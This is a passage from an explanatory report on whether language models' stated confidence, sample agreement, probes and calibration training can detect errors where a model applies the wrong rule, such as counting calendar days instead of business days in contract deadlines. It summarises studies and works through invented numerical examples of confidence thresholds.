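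*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, especially in reasoning models. But models tended to be overconfident on LSAT-AR, law school admission questions in which the solver arranges people or events according to stated rules. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that chatbots rated their legal answers between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, while their accuracy fell on modern statutory cases.

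The AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.8 pool every kind of error, so they don't show how well confidence detects wrong-rule errors, though an AUROC in that range would be useful for that purpose. The invented model also had an AUROC of 0.75, even though it reported 50% confidence on its slips and 90% on its calendar-day counts. Learning more requires looking at the point where a solution goes wrong.

### Confidence at the first wrong step

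*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested four open models on up to 550 grade-school and competition mathematics problems. After every step of a solution, the model wrote its confidence, as a percentage, that the step was correct and, as a second percentage, that all the steps so far were correct. Each model attempted each problem eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step without seeing the percentages. In a trial, Claude identified the exact step in 85 of 100 solutions with known errors and found no error in 97 of 100 error-free solutions.

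| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 (14.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Mean confidence in all steps so far, at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Mean confidence in all steps so far, in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First errors with a drop of 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
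| Comparable correct steps with such a drop | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC for telling sound steps from unsound ones | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

Over 91% of Llama's first errors, and over 98% of those in the other three models, passed without a perceptible drop in confidence. In Phi-4, the best of the four at mathematics, not one of 57 errors came with a drop. (The drop figures leave out errors in the very first step, which has no earlier confidence to fall from.)

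The AUROCs compare only steps with the same number, such as third steps with third steps. This matters because a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong, so later steps are more often unsound. Step number alone had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.74, and distrusting later steps would have worked better than relying on the percentages.

The two percentages also fit together badly. If a model is 95% sure of each of five steps, given that the earlier ones are right, it should be about 77% sure of all five, since

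$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Confidence in the whole solution didn't decline like this. At the first error, Qwen's figure was on average 9.2 points above the product of its step confidences. The models seem to have repeated their confidence in the latest step instead of accounting for the risk accumulated across all the steps so far.

How much of this applies to wrong rules? Opus 5.5 looked for arithmetic mistakes, wrong operations or formulas, misread quantities and unjustified assumptions, and Theron counts them all together. The totals still set a limit. If a share $w$ of the errors are wrong-rule errors, and a share $d$ of all errors came with a drop, then

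$$\Pr(\text{drop} \mid \text{wrong rule}) \le \frac{d}{w}$$

For Mistral, $d$ is 0.8%, so even if only a tenth of its errors were wrong rules, at most 8% of those could have come with a drop in confidence. Under the same assumption, the limit is 16% for Qwen and 87% for Llama. Llama's limit is too high to rule out much, though it falls to 17% if half the errors were wrong rules. So in at least two of the models, wrong rules can't often have caused a visible loss of confidence unless they were extremely rare.

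These results probably look better than they would if the models applied the same wrong rule every time. Theron kept only problems that a model solved in 15 to 85% of its attempts, which excluded any problem that a model always got wrong. The remaining errors come from models that sometimes found the right method, and those models are likely to show more hesitation.

High confidence after the first error is often reasonable, because a later step can follow correctly from a wrong value. A deadline count is an extreme example. Once a model has written "Saturday 19 December: day 1", every later line correctly gives the next calendar day, so low confidence would be reasonable only at the first line. If the model chose calendar days without stating it, even the first line follows correctly from that choice.

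### Supplying the doubt from outside

The models could sometimes correct an error when an experimenter lowered their stated confidence. Theron cut solutions off at the first wrong step, replaced the model's two percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. More continuations reached the right answer with 10% than with 95%: 27.5% against 21.2% for Qwen, 20.8% against 10.6% for Llama, 8.4% against 4.7% for Mistral, and 24.5% against 2.0% for Phi-4. When the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work whenever the second percentage fell below 50, the success rates with 10% rose to 38.0%, 32.5%, 9.4% and 38.5%, respectively.

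Doubt also did damage when the step was correct. With the same instruction in the prompt, Llama finished 76.2% of sound solutions correctly after a 95% and only 53.4% after a 10%. Whether injecting doubt pays depends on how often the warning is justified. If $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ is the gain on wrong steps and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ the loss on sound ones, the warning has to be right at least this often:

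$$\pi^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}} + \Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59%. For Phi-4 it is about 21%, though the small sample makes that figure uncertain.

Llama's own drops in confidence would be a poor warning by this standard. They occurred at 8.7% of first errors and 4.1% of comparable correct steps. If there are four correct steps for every first error, only about 35% of drops would occur at a first error (8.7 / (8.7 + 4 × 4.1) ≈ 0.35), so acting on them would spoil more solutions than it saved.

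All four models are small, and none is a reasoning model. They also had to rate each step while still solving the problem. Theron suggests showing a model its partial solution afresh and asking it to rate the steps again. This would show whether the model misses the error because it is generating and rating at the same time or because it lacks the basic ability to detect it.

### Errors planted in the working

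Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, separated kinds of error by deliberately introducing them. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. In the 500 clean versions, every earlier step was right. In another 900 versions, a program replaced one of the model's earlier steps with a wrong one and recalculated everything after it from the wrong value. The researchers call these 1,400 worked problems traces.

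There were five types of planted error. Replacing multiplication with addition is a wrong-rule error. Using 100 − p in place of p, for example 70% where the problem says 30%, confuses what is kept with what is removed, and could be called a wrong rule or a wrong input. Adding one to the result or multiplying it by ten imitates a slip. Giving the result in hours instead of minutes is closest to misreporting.

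The tests covered Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning off and on. When the prompt required a confidence score, the scores took only two values, at the ends of the scale, and the error rates for answers with each score were indistinguishable. Goel and colleagues don't print the two error rates, however, so it is hard to judge how small a difference they could have detected. When the prompt didn't ask for a score, the models with reasoning off didn't hedge in any of the 258 traces from each model.

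A probe of the models' internal activity distinguished corrupted traces from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in every model. It also worked when the researchers left one type of error out of its training and then tested it on that type. The AUROC was 0.930 to 1.000 for wrong-operator errors, at least 0.987 for the wrong percentage base, and 0.916 to 0.992 for results that were off by one, the hardest type.

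Some of this success may come from the text itself. When the researchers averaged activity over the whole prompt, a probe already reached about 0.91 at the embedding layer, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but hasn't yet related the tokens to one another. A planted error changes the numbers in the text, and sometimes their size or unit, so a probe can learn a good deal without relying on the model's understanding of the problem. The tests on unseen error types make it less likely that the probe uses only surface cues, but they don't rule out surface cues that several error types share.

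Detecting corruption was also of little use for predicting failure. Among traces with a planted error, Goel and colleagues tested whether the probe's score was higher when the error made the model get a final answer wrong that it otherwise got right. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance. One likely reason is that nearly every corrupted trace scored high, so there was little variation to rank them by. Kumaran found a similar but milder result in Gemma 4 31B. A probe on the activity after the answer predicted the model's choice to submit with an AUROC of 0.94, but it predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66.

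Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-4B left the probe's AUROC at about 0.99, but the model became much less accurate. With reasoning off, it solved 29.1% of the clean problems and 27.9% of the corrupted ones. With reasoning on, it solved only 12.8% and 1.2%. The test settings may partly explain the drop, because with planted errors the reasoning version wrote only about 90 tokens on average, which is very little for a reasoning model.

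### Acting on the probe

Goel and colleagues also used the probe as an alarm and tried three responses. One was to tell the model to recheck its work. Another was to have it regenerate the previous step. In the last, branch-and-pick, the model wrote four alternative next steps and the system kept the one whose internal activity looked least like an error. These are the results by error type for 65 traces from Qwen2.5-3B:

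| Planted error | Traces | Regenerating: rescued / broken | Branch-and-pick: rescued / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | 16 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage base | 11 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |

A rescued trace went from a wrong final answer to a right one, and a broken trace went from right to wrong. The instruction to recheck changed nothing in any of the 65 traces. Regenerating a step worked well for wrong units, but for the two types closest to wrong rules it rescued seven traces and broke eight. Branch-and-pick rescued only four traces in all and broke only one. On Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four and broke none. These numbers are too small to choose a policy by, and they provide no evidence that an alarm plus a second attempt fixes a wrong rule.

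Regeneration removed much of what the probe was detecting. The probe fired on 96 to 100% of corrupted traces before regeneration and 32 to 39% afterwards, without a matching gain in accuracy. Many traces would have ended in a wrong answer even without the corruption, because the models solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems with reasoning off.

That low accuracy limits what we can conclude from the confidence result. A model that usually can't solve a problem is poorly equipped to rate its answer. A stronger model, or one trained to report its confidence, might use more than two confidence values and use them better.

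A bigger limitation is that the errors were planted. If a model can multiply two numbers but its earlier working gives their sum, the text conflicts with its own calculation. There is no such conflict when a model counts calendar days because it took the clause to mean calendar days. Planted errors should therefore be easier to detect, as Gemma's success with GPT-4o's false answers also suggests, and the probes would probably do worse on errors that a model made itself. Stated confidence was uninformative even for planted errors, and the percentages also barely moved for Theron's errors, which were the models' own.

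### The missing test

No published study appears to test this directly by asking a model for its confidence in a business-day count or a contract deadline. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* uses the right kind of task, but none of its scores measures confidence. Even the answer ABSTAIN means that no valid time exists, not that the model is unsure.

The test would be fairly easy to run, because a program can calculate in advance which date each wrong rule produces. For the notice served on 18 December, an answer of 28 December suggests the model counted calendar days, and 1 January suggests it ignored holidays, but 4 January could come from either a wrong rule or a slip. To avoid this ambiguity, the experimenter would choose service dates for which the wrong rules give different results, all more than a day or two from the right one. The model would write out its count and state its confidence. The experimenter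 would then calculate one AUROC for right answers against wrong-rule errors and another for right answers against slips.

It wouldn't take a huge sample. If confidence carries no information, the AUROC from $m$ right answers and $n$ wrong-rule errors varies around 0.5 with a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

when there are few ties. With 200 right answers and 50 wrong-rule errors this is 0.046, so a result above about 0.59 would be hard to put down to chance. The harder part is getting 50 such errors out of a strong model, which may need long contracts in which the definition of a business day is pages away from the deadline.

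Small models would probably have an AUROC close to 0.5 on their wrong-rule errors. The result for a model like Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to guess. Its AUROC of 0.79 on mathematics might come mostly from slips and abandoned attempts, or it might include cases in which the model reviewed its solution and reported low confidence because it had used the wrong method.

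## Repeated sampling and calibration training

The easiest way to get a confidence number from a model is to ask it to rate a single answer, but researchers have extensively studied two other methods that might give a better one. A user can ask the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as the confidence. A developer can train the model until the confidence it reports matches how often it is right. A model trained this way seems to fall back on something close to the first method when a question is unfamiliar.

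### Agreement as confidence

Models normally pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. Suppose three invented models each work out the deadline for the notice served on 18 December ten times, in separate conversations:

| Model | Ten answers | Agreement | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule, some slips | 5 Jan seven times; 4, 6 and 7 Jan once each | 70% | 5 Jan (right) |
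| Calendar days nine times in ten | 28 Dec nine times; 5 Jan once | 90% | 28 Dec (wrong) |
| Wavers between the two rules | 28 Dec five times; 5 Jan five times | 50% | Tie |

The first model's slips produce different dates, so they lower agreement and a majority vote removes them. In the second model, 90% of the samples agree on a date that is eight days too early. If confidence is measured by agreement, the second model's wrong answer gets a higher score than the first model's right one.

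Taking more samples widens the gap in accuracy between the two models. The first model has a 70% chance of being right on each sample, so with eleven samples, more than half its answers are right in about 92% of cases. The vote can succeed with fewer right answers because the model's mistakes are spread over different dates. The second model is right 10% of the time when asked once, but with eleven samples the right date gets a majority about three times in ten thousand.

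Checking agreement across samples does expose the third model, whose choice of rule varies from run to run. Sampling is more likely to catch a wrong-rule error when the choice of rule varies more, but models are often consistently right or consistently wrong on a given question. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The model was right all ten times on 48.2% of the questions and wrong all ten times on 36.5%, though its wrong answers to a question weren't necessarily the same. Only about 15% of the questions had mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics data, 61% of responses came from questions that the model solved in all 50 attempts or in none.

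### A test in which stability tracked accuracy

Agreement among repeated answers can look like an excellent guide to correctness when most wrong answers differ from one another. In *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer asked Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast how many hours were played in each of eight sports leagues in the season ending in 2023, including playoffs but not overtime. Each model answered five times per league with web search on, and the engineer ran the whole set twice, which gave 320 answers in 64 groups of five.

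The engineer scored accuracy as one minus the relative error, and defined stability as one minus the standard deviation of the five answers divided by their mean. In a linear fit across the 64 groups, stability accounted for 94% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.94). The R² for self-reported confidence was 0.02.

Another 320 questions, bringing the total to 640, asked for the winning score in each league's final game, with web search off. These served as a filter, and dropping the 12 groups in which the model declined to answer them raised the R² to 0.995.

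Part of this fit follows from arithmetic. If four of the five answers are exactly right and the fifth is too high by a small fraction $e$, average accuracy falls by $e/5$ and stability falls by roughly twice that, so the points lie near a line whatever caused the error. Also, 93% of the answers were more than 90% accurate.

The questions did produce some systematic errors, and measuring stability did not detect the ones that repeated. For two little-known leagues, models sometimes guessed the number of games and consistently guessed too high, and this wrong input made their totals stable but inaccurate. The filter removed a clear case from ChatGPT-5-mini because the model had declined to answer the simpler question about the same league.

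ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok also made an error much like applying a wrong rule. For the National Football League, each reported total game time, including breaks, instead of playing time in one of its five answers. Because the other four answers differed, stability fell along with accuracy, and the method worked. If a model had made this error all five times, and games lasted three times as long as the play in them, stability would have been 100% and accuracy −100%. The filter wouldn't have helped, because it checks whether a model has information about a league, and a model could give every score correctly and still add up the wrong hours.

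### Semantic entropy and the errors it left out

This limit is as old as the best-known version of the method. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem that free-text answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. They sampled ten answers, grouped those that implied each other, and measured how spread out the groups were. In its simplest form, with $p_c$ as the share of answers in group $c$, semantic entropy is

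$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

An entropy of zero means that every answer has the same meaning. Of the three invented models above, the one with scattered slips has an entropy of 0.94, the one with the wavering wrong rule has 0.69, and the one with the settled wrong rule has 0.33, which makes it look the safest.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. But Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they called confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that could change with a different random seed. They excluded errors learned from bad training data and "systematic failures of reasoning or generalization", and wrote that the method doesn't help when outputs are systematically bad. A model that always counts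 calendar days makes the kind of error they excluded.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measured the effect of that exclusion. It defines an error as self-consistent if all fifteen samples are wrong and have the same meaning as the model's default answer. According to Althoubi's summary, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, which is slightly worse than chance. Self-consistent errors were at least as frequent in larger models, and four different kinds of detection method all performed poorly on them. A probe that used a second model did better.

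Strong agreement among GPT-4.1's answers also did not reliably mean they were correct. Althoubi's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that on the GPQA science questions, the model was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed. GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement of the models tested, 0.89, but the weakest link between agreement and correctness.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why a model's samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they used separate runs to estimate which wrong answers the model favors, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. In five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement found when the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition,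 though those data came from a different sampling procedure. Most of the agreement therefore seems to reflect a stable preference for one wrong answer. If so, drawing more samples measures that preference more precisely but doesn't correct it.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), Althoubi reports that majority voting lowered accuracy on 57% of GPQA problems for one small model and 66% for another. Neither agreement among the answers nor token-level entropy could identify the problems on which to skip the vote. Althoubi also tried seven methods of giving confident answers more weight, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain majority vote.

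Polling different models has a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple choice makes some coincidence inevitable, but different models also seem prone to the same misreadings.

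### A reward for honest confidence

Calibration training uses something that sampling lacks, an answer key. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer a question, state a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1, and receive a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 2p - p^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

To see why honesty pays, let $q$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The average reward is then

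$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is a penalty that is zero only when $p = q$. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence gives an average reward of −0.27, while stating 30% gives 0.09. The training algorithm has the model attempt each question several times and makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

However, the reward can't give the model knowledge it lacks. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 deadlines right, counts calendar days on the other 20, and has no internal sign of which is which. Its best policy is to state 80% every time, for an average reward of 0.64. Like the constant model, it would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the 20 errors. A model that could tell the cases apart would earn 0.80, so training encourages the model to find a distinguishing sign if one exists.

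On factual questions, training greatly improved calibration in the April 2026 study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated more than 70% confidence in 1,482 of its wrong answers (88.6%) before training and in 63 (3.9%) afterwards. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Some of the change came from lower confidence overall, as the average fell from 87% to 40%. But the model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When it stated at least 70% confidence, it was right 24% of the time before training and 78% afterwards.

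Guo and colleagues also trained a version that writes an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning. This is appealing for deadlines because a warning would be most useful when the model decides which days count. On 1,100 held-out questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 39% to 76%, but the share of right answers with one also rose, from about 8% to 36%. The model's instructions were to use the marker when it was uncertain about a fact, and a model may misread "business days" without doubting any fact.

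All these questions ask for facts, so the study can't show whether training lowers confidence in wrong-rule errors. Its mathematical analysis suggests one obstacle. In an idealized training step, the reward only shifts probability among lines of reasoning the model already produces. If a model never counts business days under a certain clause, for example, training has no correct attempt to reward.

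### Missing examples of doubt

Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B failed for a related reason. Under a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan limited training to questions where its most common answer was right. Almost every remaining target was 95%, so the model had few examples of when to report less. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

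Cacioli then put the 893 discarded questions back, a change that wasn't in the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. The retrained model rated almost every answer either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and on 22% of those it rated 5%. AUROC reached only 0.616 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test absent from the training data. Accuracy on trivia was still 7.5 points below the starting level.

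The choice of target matters a great deal when a model applies the wrong rule. Because Cacioli counted right answers, a question that the model always gets wrong has a target of 5%, even if all ten answers agree. A developer without an answer key might use agreement as the target instead, which would teach the second invented model to state 90% confidence in the answer 28 December.

Wang and colleagues found a shortage of doubt in reasoning models too. They used the same reward as Guo and colleagues. The difficulty is that a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to try. If it states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push toward that value is

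$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for that value and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all the values it tries. Take a question that the model always gets wrong. If it states 95% in 99 attempts out of 100 and 10% in the other, the push toward 10% is about 0.009. If it stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.22, or 25 times as strong.

In their training run with Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To address this, Wang and colleagues add a supervised stage before the reward training. They give the model equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, including low confidence after wrong answers, but train it to imitate the reasoning only when the answer was right.

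| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Reward only | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

All the training was on mathematics. The reward alone improved AUROC on the final benchmarks, although AUROC had stayed flat during the run, and combining the reward with the supervised stage did best throughout. The gains in AUROC were much smaller on other tasks. There, the supervised stage alone lowered AUROC while nearly halving the calibration error, so a company that checked only calibration would have missed the decline.

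### What trained confidence tracks

The most informative evidence on why the skill transfers so poorly comes from *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), in which Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out any reasoning. They made each prediction before answering, and a probe read it from their internal activity.

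The design separates two quantities that usually rise and fall together. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor. With $M$ options and $H$ as the entropy of the probabilities,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

With four options, the two can come apart completely:

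| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on the right option, the rest split evenly | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% on one wrong option, the rest split evenly | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The last row is the multiple-choice equivalent of consistently applying the wrong rule. In that case, a signal that tracks accuracy is low, while a signal that tracks consistency is as high as it is for a right answer.

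Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on held-out topics (0.04). After training, the probe's reading had a correlation of 0.73. This apparent success is an average over two different patterns.

On medical topics absent from training, such as ophthalmology, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

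On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The model gave the right option an average probability of only 45% on these questions, so there were plenty of errors to detect. Its confidence was low even where it consistently chose a wrong option. The held-out questions were new but of a very familiar kind. They were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training questions included additions with one-digit numbers and harder multiplications.

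Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on every dataset. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Confidence tracked consistency on every dataset for models trained on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions in meaning, the closer confidence came to consistency (a correlation of 0.49).

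The order of learning supports the same account. Confidence began to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, it came to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions, while on held-out topics it kept tracking consistency. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, the consistency tracking remained but most of the accuracy tracking disappeared.

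Their explanation is that the models learn two separate skills. One is measuring how concentrated their own answer probabilities are, which works on any question. The other is learning how accurate they are on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from a list of past results. The second skill can catch a consistent error, but only on kinds of question where there are past results to learn from. Elsewhere, a firmly held false belief may produce the same internal signal as a firmly held true one, so the model may be unable to detect the error.

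The tests used small models compressed to save memory, and larger models that write out their reasoning might do better. Consistency is still useful, since even on the medical questions the trained confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. But it fails to reveal the errors a model makes when it consistently applies a wrong rule.

### A rule absent from training

Suppose a developer trains a model's confidence on general questions, and the model then reads a contract that defines a business day as any day on which a certain port is open. If the model habitually takes such clauses to mean weekdays, its sampled answers will agree, and the evidence from Yax and colleagues suggests that its trained confidence will be high. Confidence would fall only if the unfamiliar definition made the model's answers vary, and ordinary repeated sampling would also reveal that variation.

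Training on deadlines would help with the rules that the training covers. If the examples include port-day clauses and the correct dates, the model can learn that it usually gets these clauses wrong, as the arithmetic models did with multiplication. It might also learn the rule itself.

A new rule in familiar wording could be the most dangerous case. Yax and colleagues compared questions by their whole meaning, and in their arithmetic data similar questions used the same few operations. But two forty-page contracts can match except for one definition that changes every deadline. A model with an excellent record on the first contract might carry its high confidence over to the second, where it's wrong every time. No one seems to have tested this, but nothing in the training would prevent it.

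Fixing this requires more labeled examples, and someone has to supply the correct date for each one. That is feasible for a clause that appears in thousands of contracts, but when a clause was negotiated for a single contract, there are no past results from which a model could learn that it misreads the clause.

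## Confidence thresholds and the errors that pass them

The usual way to use a confidence score is to compare it with a threshold chosen in advance. The system accepts an answer if its score is at or above the threshold, and otherwise withholds it or refers it to a person. The score can be the model's self-reported confidence, a token probability, or the share of repeated samples that agree.

Raising the cut-off usually means fewer wrong dates and more work for reviewers. To measure both effects, let $c_i$ and $z_i$ again be the confidence in answer $i$ and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and let $\tau$ be the cut-off. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]$ is 1 when the system accepts answer $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, so the number of accepted answers is

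$$N_\tau = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]$$

Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{N_\tau}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{1}{N_\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]$$

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk and coverage at every possible cut-off. It is made by accepting answers one at a time, from most to least confident (tied answers together), and plotting the selective risk against the coverage after each step. For example, if four answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and only the third is wrong, the risk is 0% at 25% and 50% coverage, 33% at 75%, and 25% at full coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular summary of performance, with a smaller area meaning lower risk overall.

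Useful confidence gives a curve that falls steeply as coverage shrinks, and useless confidence gives a flat one. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) has examples of both tendencies. It scored each answer by the gap between the model's probabilities for its two favorite options. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong:

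| Model and language | All answers | Top 80% | Top 60% | Top 40% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 | 44.3 | 35.4 |
| Jais, English | 63.1 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 54.3 |

For Qwen in English, a strict cut-off removes most of the errors, although it also refers four fifths of the questions. For Jais in Arabic, more than half of even the most confident fifth of answers are wrong. (The English and Arabic questions came from different test sets, so language may not be the only reason for the gap.)

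### A thousand deadlines

In this invented example, a confidence threshold appears to work. A model calculates 1,000 deadlines and gets 900 right. Sixty of the 100 errors come from applying the wrong rule, such as counting calendar days, and their confidence scores are distributed like those of the right answers. The other 40 are slips and similar errors, which tend to have lower scores.

| Cut-off | Right answers accepted | Wrong-rule errors accepted | Other errors accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong-rule errors referred |
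|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 60 | 40 | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 855 | 57 | 20 | 93.2% | 8.3% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 810 | 54 | 10 | 87.4% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 450 | 30 | 2 | 48.2% | 6.6% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 90% |

At a cut-off of 0.9, selective risk falls from 10% to 7.3%, but the improvement comes entirely from errors that don't involve a wrong rule. The system refers 30 of those 40 errors and only 6 of the 60 wrong-rule errors. Referring the same number of cases at random, 12.6% of the total, would catch 7 or 8 wrong-rule errors on average. Wrong-rule errors make up 60% of all errors and 84% of the errors that get through.

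Moving the cut-off can't fix this. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that the system accepts at some cut-off. Wrong-rule errors have the same spread of confidence, so $a$ is also the share of them that it accepts. If $b$ is the share of other errors accepted, then

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{60a + 40b}{960a + 40b} \ge \frac{60a}{960a} = 6.25\%$$

At best, a threshold removes all the other errors and leaves one wrong-rule error for every 15 right answers. Referring 90% of the wrong-rule errors means also referring 90% of the right answers. As long as the other errors score lower, they take up more than their share of the referrals, so the threshold always catches fewer wrong-rule errors than randomly selecting the same number of answers would.

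Rescaling the scores wouldn't help either, because it doesn't change their order. A threshold's performance depends on how well the score ranks cases by likely correctness (*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, 2026).

Better ranking would make a big difference. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the smallest share of cases that any system must withhold to bring an overall error rate $\mu$ down to a selective risk of $\alpha$:

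$$\text{share withheld} \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

With $\mu = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is 5.3%, so a score that ranked every error below every correct answer would reach a 5% risk by referring 53 deadlines out of 1,000. The confidence score in the example can't reach 5% even by referring 900.

### Confident errors about definitions and law

The example assumes that confidence doesn't separate wrong-rule errors from right answers. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) provides some evidence of how close real models come to that. It posed questions whose answers depend on a local definition, such as a group's special meaning for a word, without showing the model the definition. On 456 synthetic questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.617. Disagreement among ten samples did no better, at 0.616.

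The results were worst for common words with a new meaning, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.463, slightly below chance, and disagreement had an AUROC of 0.557. A contract that defines "business day" in an unusual way creates the same situation, because the model can always apply the ordinary meaning and nothing prompts it to look further. Another system, Jev, had an AUROC of 0.636 on questions from CUAD, a collection of commercial contracts, when it lacked the definition.

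Once the model received the definition, the same confidence signal flagged errors well. So a company whose software sends the model the deadline clause but not the definitions page would do better to fix the software than to adjust the cut-off. A model that receives all forty pages but overlooks the definition is probably more like one that never received it, since both answers rest on the term's ordinary meaning.

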